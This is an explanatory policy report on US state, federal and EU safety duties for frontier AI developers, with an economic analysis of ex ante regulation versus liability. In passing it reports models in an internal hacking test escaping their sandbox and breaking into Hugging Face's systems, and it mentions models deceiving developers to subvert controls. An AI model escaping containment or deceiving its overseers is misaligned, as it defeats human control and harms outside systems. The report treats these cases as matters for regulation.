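# Safety duties and accountability for AI developers: the case for acting before harm, and the objections of startups and open-source developers

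## Who the developers are and what they are asked to answer for

Safety duties for AI developers are legal obligations on the companies and people who build AI models. They require a developer to look for serious dangers in a model and reduce them, and often to tell a regulator or the public what it found. They are controversial mainly because many of them apply before the model has hurt anyone.

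In September 2025 California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first enforceable framework in the United States for the most advanced AI systems, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three federal proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. Resistance comes mainly from startups and their investors, and from developers who publish their models for anyone to download. The first group argues that the cost of complying falls hardest on them. The second argues that many duties assume a control over the model that they gave up when they released it. Both arguments depend on who controls what between a model's training and its use.

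### From training to use

The models in question are general-purpose, so the same model can draft a letter, write software and answer questions about chemistry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how companies make them. The developer first gathers and cleans a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, it runs that data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, while an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that determine its output. The weights are in effect the product, since anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. In post-training, the developer then shapes the model's behaviour, for instance by rewarding useful answers and training it to refuse requests for help with a crime. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop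 from scratch.

Up to this point one company controls nearly everything, including the testing, even if it rents its chips and buys some of its data. Developers run evaluations, which test whether a model can do dangerous things such as break into computer systems. Where no law applies, developers decide how many evaluations to run and what to publish. Outsiders know little about this work, and least about models that a company uses internally and has not released.

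How much control a developer keeps over a model depends on how it releases the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly sell access. They keep the weights, the model's trained parameters, on servers they control, and customers use an app or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), which carries requests to the model and returns its answers. A developer that hosts a model this way can monitor and limit its use, cut off an abusive customer, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. The alternative is to release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer then loses all of those controls over each downloaded copy.

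For example, in October 2026 the New York startup Reflection AI put the weights of its first model, Beam, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* that the company also provided code templates for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, and tools for measuring how a user's changes affect the model's abilities and safety guardrails. Users can therefore check whether fine-tuning has weakened the guardrails, but Reflection has no practical way to make them do so.

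A downstream developer is a person or company that adapts or builds on a model made by someone else. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, put their number in the thousands, ranging from individuals to multinational corporations. Some fine-tune the model, while others leave its weights unchanged and write software that lets it use a web browser or carry out a long task by itself. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of what the original training cost. Downstream developers can do it freely with open weights, or through an API within the limits the host sets.

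The last step is the product. ChatGPT is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat interface, web access and filters that screen what goes in and out. Those filters provide some of the protection, and a person who downloads a model's weights does not get them. When OpenAI published two open-weight models, it warned in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that developers would in some contexts need to add safeguards to match those built into its paid service.

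Knowledge of a model, like control over it, is split between developers. A downstream developer may know little about how the original model was made and can weaken its safeguards without noticing, while the original developer cannot foresee every change others will make. Williams and colleagues call this "distributed responsibility".

A model's abilities can also spread through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This doesn't require a copy of the teacher's weights, and researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples. A company that never publishes its weights can therefore still lose some control over who gets similar abilities.

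### Open weights and open source

The term "open source" comes from software, where it means that anyone may use, study, modify and share a program, and has the source code needed to do so. Journalists and politicians often use it more loosely for any downloadable model. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard software definition, has since extended it to AI. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires a developer to share the parameters, the code used to prepare the data and train the model, and all the training data that it can legally pass on, with a detailed description of the rest. In this report, open-source AI means a model that anyone may use, study, modify and share, released with its weights and at least some of the other materials needed to do so.

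Few well-known models meet the definition. When volunteers checked a sample, Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, passed. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or came with incompatible legal terms. Headlines called Beam open source, but the items Deutscher lists include no training data, so "open-weight" is the safer description.

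The distinction affects which developers an exemption would cover. An exemption only for open-source AI in the strict sense would exclude most downloadable models. One based only on the licence would cover large companies as well as small volunteer projects, because both can use the same permissive licences. OpenAI, for example, released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0.

### The companies, projects and platforms

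A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Several laws define the category by the computation used in training; SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Brookings estimated that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

Startups are much harder to describe as a group. Many train no models. They pay for access to someone else's, write software around it and sell the result to, say, law firms or clinics. At the other extreme is Reflection, which trained Beam over two months on several thousand high-end chips. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, reported a $25 billion valuation for the company and a $6.3 billion deal for computing power. Both kinds of company count as "startups" in a legislative hearing, but they differ greatly in their ability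 to pay for a safety team.

A single company can also change category quickly. Cursor, a startup that sells a coding tool, was worth $29.3 billion according to VentureBeat when it released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Users found traces of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Cursor confirmed that it had built on that model. In eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computation. If so, Cursor used roughly three times as much computation on the model as Moonshot had, far more than the 1% that Williams and colleagues give as typical. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor then began training models from scratch on hardware from SpaceX, which had obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. A rule that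 sorted companies by type would have had to reclassify Cursor from a downstream developer to a company that trains its own models.

Venture investors fund the startups, buying stakes in young companies in the hope that a few will grow very large. They don't train models themselves, but a rule that raises costs or delays a product affects the value of their stakes. Brookings found some investors worried that a law would raise their companies' costs through indirect expectations, even if it did not cover them, while others saw good internal governance as a sign that a company was ready to last.

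The term "open-source developer" covers just as wide a range. Hedlin (2026) observed in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies. The best known are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. In the United States, Reflection, Thinking Machines Lab and the chipmaker Nvidia publish open models, and OpenAI, Google and Meta publish some while keeping others closed. Some open models are close to the frontier. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability.

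The same label also covers people who have no company. In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) complained that policy proposals tend to assume one company that develops a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. Much open-source software comes from non-profits, small teams and volunteers who have no customer accounts and no way of knowing who uses their work. Popularity does not necessarily bring in money to pay for compliance. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Mozilla figures showing that open models account for 20% of usage and 4% of revenue.

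Hosting platforms distribute open developers' models to everyone else. Hugging Face carries more than two million models, but about 200 of them account for nearly half of all downloads, so checking just those would cover a large share of what people download. A platform can also remove a dangerous model, which deters casual misuse but does not affect copies already downloaded. Even so, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats platforms and the businesses that deploy the models as the main remaining places to check who is using a model and for what.

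### Before the harm and after it

Suppose someone uses a model to find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software and write a program that locks its patient records.

An ex ante duty is a legal duty that applies before any harm has occurred. Here it would have required the developer, months earlier, to test whether the model could find and exploit such flaws, and to write down what it would do if the model could. A developer that skipped the test would be in breach even if nobody ever attacked a hospital. Ex post liability is an obligation to pay for harm after it has occurred, usually decided by a court. Here the hospital would sue over its losses, and the court would decide whether the developer, the attacker or someone else must pay.

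Developer accountability is broader than either. It means that developers must explain their safety decisions to others and face consequences when those decisions are poor. The developer of the model in the hospital case would have to say why it judged the model fit for release, what it knew at the time and who made the decision. The consequence might be a fine, damages or an order to withdraw the model. Developers can be held accountable in this way through a lawsuit or through an inspection when nothing has gone wrong.

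Laws and bills ask six things of developers:

- The developer writes a safety framework, a plan for assessing and reducing the severe risks of its models.
- It tests each model for dangerous abilities and checks whether the safeguards hold.
- It discloses the plan and the main results to the public or to a regulator.
- It accepts outside checks, by a government body or an independent assessor, on whether its measures are adequate.
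- It reports serious incidents to the authorities within a set time.
- It pays for harm that its models cause.

Planning, testing, disclosure and outside checks are ex ante duties, which apply before harm occurs, and paying for harm afterward is ex post liability. Incident reporting is harder to classify because it follows an event, but the event may not have hurt anyone.

The largest companies already do some of this. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, mostly voluntarily. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to make testing, independent assessment and incident reporting mandatory (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

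People agree much less about how far down the chain such duties should reach. Suppose the model in the hospital case was open-weight. A company trained and tested it. A stranger fine-tuned it until it stopped refusing harmful requests, then uploaded the altered copy to a hosting platform. A startup built that copy into a tool for finding software flaws, and the attacker was one of the startup's customers. The original developer may first hear of the attack on the news. Developers usually publish a model card, a document describing the model, alongside the weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a model card cannot allocate responsibility between the parties. The courts have not done so either. In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya knew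 of no precedent on whether it is negligent to release a frontier open-weight model that later enables a large attack.

Deciding when a duty should begin can be as hard as deciding who should bear it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test of hacking ability, running with their usual refusals reduced, had escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to Mishcon de Reya, OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem. It is clear which developer should answer for this, since OpenAI held the weights and ran the test. But the break-in happened during testing, so a duty that began only when a model went on sale would have started too late to prevent it. The question is therefore which of the six duties should fall on the frontier company, the startup, the volunteer project or the platform, and whether each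 should begin during development, at release or only after someone is harmed.

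## What current laws and bills require of developers

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union already have laws for frontier developers. Members of Congress have made three proposals, but none has passed. The mildest of these laws and proposals requires a developer to publish its safety plan and report accidents, while the strictest would bar it from releasing a model until the government approved.

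### Disclosure in California

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and deals only with catastrophic risk. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one in which the model helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

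The attack on a hospital's patient records in the previous section would probably fall outside SB 53's definition and be left to other laws, because a person directed it and one hospital's losses would rarely reach a billion dollars.

The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risk, draws on industry standards and outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights from theft, and governs internal use of its models. The company decides what level of danger would stop a release, but departing from its published framework violates the statute. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a regulator will find it harder to prove that a company broke a vague promise. The company must review the framework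 every year and publish any material change within 30 days.

The second document is a transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic version gives the release date, the intended uses, the kinds of output the model produces and a way for users to contact the developer. Large developers must add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and of what outside evaluators did. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the public would otherwise be unlikely to hear about.

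California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. Loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. OpenAI's models escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, but the damage was to computer systems, so the episode does not seem to qualify as a loss of control. It might qualify under a separate category, for models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls, but only if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

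The state learns most of this from the companies themselves, so it relies heavily on employees who are willing to contradict their employer. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report safety risks or violations. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, and a whistleblower who wins in court can recover legal fees. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

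### How New York and Illinois differ

New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. IAPP's *The new frontier* explains that Governor Kathy Hochul made her approval conditional on an amendment she had negotiated with the legislature. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* found the act's scope and core requirements largely identical to those of California's SB 53. The New York act exempts universities engaged in research and applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York.

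The Illinois legislature sent its own version, SB 315, to the governor in June 2026, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists it among the three state laws enacted. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York and Illinois can also fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also requires developers to file a statement of who owns them and pay fees towards the cost of oversight.

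The largest difference between the state laws is that Illinois's SB 315 requires an audit. Starting in 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, and the law sets detailed rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and published report. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 315 takes effect in January 2027, but the duty to publish a framework, like the audit requirement, starts in 2028.

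All three states would let a developer comply by meeting a designated federal standard substantially equivalent to their own, though Illinois would also require that standard to include audits at least as rigorous as its own. A company that sells its models nationwide has little reason to run a separate safety programme for each state, and Davis Wright Tremaine conclude that the three laws already amount to a national standard in practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

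### "Trust but verify"

These laws follow the "trust but verify" approach proposed in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. Frontier companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the laws rely on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. The disclosures are also meant to help legislators understand the risks well enough to write better rules later.

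The American Enterprise Institute, which is generally sceptical of regulation, accepts the first half of this design. In its report, it calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. If a statute had named particular tests in 2025, every leading model might well pass them now.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that under SB 53 California has no systematic way to find out whether a company is keeping its commitments. Enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Governor Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but he has also said that it "does a little, not enough".

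Singer and colleagues are more favourable to SB 53, yet they ask for much the same repairs. They want California to increase the number of people able to evaluate models and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They leave the state to settle some basic questions, including how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Until it does, a company can satisfy the wording of the law with a document from which an outsider learns very little. The audit in Illinois will help to show whether a company did what it wrote down, but not necessarily whether that was enough.

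### Duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires more than disclosure. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI cover models "with systemic risk", which is roughly the EU's term for frontier models, although its compute threshold is lower than California's. Article 55 lists what their providers must do:

- Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
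- Assess and mitigate systemic risks.
- Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

EU law itself requires developers to reduce risk, so a developer there can fully follow its own safety framework and still break the law if the Commission finds its safeguards inadequate. In California, a developer breaks the law if it ignores its framework.

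Article 55 is short and general, so a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A signatory writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. The code sets deadlines for a first incident report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A breach can count even if nobody is physically hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would fit these categories more easily than California's. A company that hasn't signed must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does.

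The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market that day have until August 2027 to comply. The Act gave the Commission the power to enforce the duties from 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

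### Audits, verification organisations and stop orders

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would combine disclosure with two kinds of outside checks and a power to stop a model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and Trahan released a revised version in November. The revision keeps the basic mechanisms, which the July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), describes in detail.

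A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Large developers would have to publish frameworks that met those requirements and hire an auditor once a year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. The developer would pay the auditor, but otherwise neither could have a financial interest in the other.

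For the very largest developers, the July bill adds independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed outside bodies that assess whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. An auditor might report that a company ran all the tests it had promised, but an IVO would have to say whether those were the right tests. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes this as an ongoing assessment, in which the IVO can see unredacted records at any time. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

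To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan listing the benchmarks and methods it intended to use, its staff's qualifications and its procedure for making a developer correct a fault. The Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The government would approve the tests without having to write them. In a supporting statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman argued that a competitive market of verifiers could keep pace with the technology, unlike a fixed set of rules. Freedman heads Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this approach.

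Developers in such a market would choose their own verifier, and might choose a lenient one. The bill tries to deter leniency by taking away an IVO's licence if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. An IVO could also lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on whether IVOs were still independent of the industry. These incentives are sensible, but they work best after something has visibly gone wrong, so a lenient IVO could keep its licence for years if its clients were lucky.

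The standard an IVO applies is also less strict than it may sound. Under the July text, safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. If the IVO multiplies the two, the expected loss is $1 billion, and a model with $2 billion in anticipated benefits passes. Another IVO might find any such chance of a trillion-dollar disaster unacceptable. The definition doesn't specify which is right, or whether it matters that the benefits go to the developer's customers while strangers bear the risk.

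A stop order would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could rest on a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a new finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes. Most other breaches would carry penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

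The July bill would also have made these orders the federal government's only way to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases on criteria it has not specified. The bill would instead have set out a test and a deadline for developers, and involved a judge.

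The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is somewhat wider than those in the state laws. It includes help with a "cyber weapon", so using a model to write software for attacking hospitals across the country could qualify if the damage was large enough. The bill also counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured. Under the bill, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

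The bill's provisions on pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law, have changed most. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill began in June as a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The narrower July bill barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and verification, or incident reporting, but left states free to regulate how people use AI. Even so, Trahan's summary named SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause was aimed at. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to this clause and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations.

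The November revision made the federal rules a floor, so states may demand more of developers but not less. The other major change, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), is a new category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems autonomously train more powerful successors. The bill may have lost some support because of the revision. The July version had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

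### Approval before release

Under licensing, a developer may not release a model without prior approval, so government delay keeps the model off the market. Under an emergency order like the one in the July FRONTIER bill, a model can go on sale unless the government finds a reason to stop it, so delay favours the developer.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system for advanced models. IVOs would assess each model, and a regulator in the Commerce Department would decide whether it could be released. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), written before the bill appeared, Schiff argued for independent monitors inside AI companies and compared AI with social media, where Congress left companies to regulate themselves.

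According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models around the time of the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, before political opinion in Washington turned against such rules. Licensing has since returned in practice, without a statute. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, and the administration then held back some releases. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law.

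The SAFE AI Act would involve the government more directly than MONITOR and FRONTIER, which both rely on private verifiers. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced it on 19 November 2026 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and followed the outline with a discussion draft. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government safety standards, both before release and before internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models.

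SAFE is the only one of the three that directly addresses how fast a company may advance. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require a company to set and keep to limits on how quickly its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to developing them. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as enough authority to ban fully automated AI research.

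The draft's weakness is that most of its measures would not begin for 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. SAFE is the only bipartisan proposal of the three, with one Republican backer, Maloy. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The table puts the laws and bills side by side. The FRONTIER penalties come from the July text.

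| Law or bill | Main duties | Enforcer | Penalty or sanction | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a framework and model reports; report incidents | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar to SB 53, with 72-hour incident reports | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
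| SB 315 (Illinois) | Similar to RAISE, plus a yearly audit | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties apply since August 2025; Commission powers since August 2026 |
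| FRONTIER Act | Audits, ongoing verification, emergency orders | Commerce Department; federal and participating state attorneys general | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an order | Bill, revised November 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Commerce Department | No release without approval | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing against government standards | Commerce Department | Secretary can block a model | Discussion draft |

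### Compliance so far, and who writes the standard

The first official reports on how California's SB 53 is working are due by 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly summaries of critical safety incidents, and the attorney general will publish yearly summaries of whistleblower reports. Both will be anonymous, so readers may learn what kinds of incident occurred but not which companies were responsible. This protects companies that report honestly, but makes it hard for customers and investors to tell which developers are careful. Evidence from New York and Illinois will take longer because their laws have not yet taken effect.

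Safety groups argue that the main problem is that companies still write the standards by which others judge them, and that better reporting would not solve it. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, among them Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the leaders of the Senate. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that left states free to go further. They cited that summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts, and complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They argued that without independent access, neither the public nor legislators could tell whether companies were keeping even their own commitments.

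The three proposals in Congress meet these demands to different degrees. All of them now leave stronger state laws in place, as the letter asked, and would bring in outside evaluators, although the groups might doubt the independence of a verifier that a developer had chosen. SAFE comes closest to what the groups want on standards, because the government would write them. FRONTIER is furthest from it. Its July text let the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for what a framework covers, but Hashim and colleagues find no binding federal safety standards in the revised bill.

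SB 53 lets a company lower its own safety standard as long as it publishes the change and a justification. In November, the signatories of a public statement accused Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". A government wouldn't need to design any tests to prevent this. It could, for example, require an outside body to approve any change that loosened a framework. Defenders of company-written standards argue that officials don't yet know enough to write good ones, and that a bad standard could stay in law for years. This is a serious argument against detailed technical rules, but a less convincing one for letting companies lower their own standards.

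California is considering stronger rules. In November 2026, a report that Newsom had commissioned recommended independent monitors in the laboratories, emergency shutdown orders and the authority to "cap" recursive self-improvement. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations, starting in January. Legislators introduced several bills on 7 December, the first day of the new session. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes them as covering subjects including independent oversight and self-improving AI. One of them, SB 27, would limit how much of its computing power a company may devote to AI research and impose a delay before the company could use a new model for that research. Mowshowitz endorses the bill in *RTFB* (2026), but would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier, for fear that the state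 would implement it poorly or too aggressively.

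## Why act before harm occurs, and whether it is too early to do so

Every law and bill in the previous section makes developers do something before their models have hurt anyone. Legislators had a simpler option. They could have left developers alone and relied on courts to make them pay for any harm, which is how the law treats most accidents. The case for going further rests on five premises:

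1. Some of the harms would be very large or impossible to reverse.
2. The company that caused them could not pay for them.
3. The harm might be slow to appear or hard to trace to its source.
4. Developers know more about their models than outsiders do.
5. Competition punishes a company that slows down alone.

These premises support different duties, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

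### When the courts are enough

The standard comparison of the two approaches is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), a working paper that a law journal published in 1984. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, named four factors that should decide between liability and regulation. By regulation he meant safety rules that apply before harm occurs.

| Factor | Favours liability when | Favours regulation when |
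|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company understands its own risks better than officials do | Officials understand the risk better, or the danger is obvious |
| Ability to pay | The company's assets cover the harm | The harm could exceed the company's assets |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can tell who hurt them and will sue | The harm is slow, scattered or hard to trace |
| Administrative cost | Usually, since courts act only after an accident | Seldom, since officials must check people who never cause harm |

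Liability works well when someone cuts down a tree in a garden, because that person knows better than any inspector whether it might hit the neighbour's garage and can usually pay for the damage. It works less well for nuclear accidents and widespread exposure to asbestos, because the losses can exceed any company's assets and a cancer may appear decades after its cause.

A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), turns the comparison into mathematics. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, which falls as spending rises, and *h* the size of the harm. Society does best when the company chooses the *x* that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm, which is the harm multiplied by its probability:

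x + p(x) · h

A company that faces only liability minimises something else:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Here *q* is the chance that a victim sues, *y* is the company's assets, and *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If victims always sue and the company can pay in full, the two expressions are identical and the company takes the right amount of care without a regulator. If either condition fails, the company takes too little care.

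Regulators can compel companies to take care, but they do not know how much harm each company might cause, so they set one standard to suit the average. Companies that are safer than average then spend too much on precautions, and the more dangerous ones spend too little.

In Shavell's numerical example, the possible harms range evenly from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best single standard requires everyone to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone works better than that standard when people have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of facing a lawsuit, and also at $70,000 and 65%. At $60,000 and 50%, the standard works better. Using both is often better than using either alone. In the $80,000 case, the best standard drops to $70 because most people already spend more than that for fear of a lawsuit, and the standard is needed only for the least dangerous few.

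This result supports a fairly modest set of duties that apply before harm occurs, combined with liability, unless liability is so weak that it adds nothing. But the basic model assumes that companies know how much harm they could cause and that the regulator knows the range, and neither is true of frontier AI. The four factors still help identify which facts matter.

### A company that cannot pay

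A judgment-proof company has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a company treats any liability greater than its assets as equal to its assets. A utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the most it can lose is $100 million.

To illustrate, suppose an AI developer could spend $3 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of its model causing $10 billion of harm from 0.1% to 0.01%. The expected harm falls from $10 million to $1 million, so the precaution saves society $9 million, three times what it costs. But if the developer has only $500 million in assets, it can pay no more than that in damages, and its expected payments fall from $500,000 to $50,000. It would be spending $3 million to save $450,000, so it declines.

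The developer would need about $3.3 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself, assuming victims always sue. With $5 billion in assets and a 50% chance of a lawsuit, the precaution would reduce its expected liability by only $2.25 million, less than the precaution costs, so it would still decline. Shavell found that a negligence rule strengthens the incentive, since a company that takes proper care owes nothing, but in this example it only lowers the break-even point to $3 billion.

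An ex ante duty does not depend on the developer's assets in the same way, because the authorities can enforce it while the company is still solvent. But the penalty must be large enough to deter a breach. Suppose the developer had promised this precaution in its published safety framework under California's SB 53. Even if it were certain to pay a single maximum penalty of $1 million, it would be better off breaking its promise. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, it would be worse off by the third day.

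The larger the harm, the more developers are judgment-proof. The largest companies could pay for a $10 billion loss, and so could a startup like Reflection if its $25 billion valuation is a fair guide to what its owners could lose. Almost no developer could pay for a $1 trillion loss. Cutting the risk of a loss that size from 0.1% to 0.01% would be worth $900 million to society, but a company with $25 billion to lose would spend at most $22.5 million on it. The second premise therefore matters most if the first one is right.

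It also doesn't fit the laws well. The smaller a company is, the less liability deters it, yet SB 53 places its heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. That makes sense only if small companies are unlikely to build models that could do so much damage.

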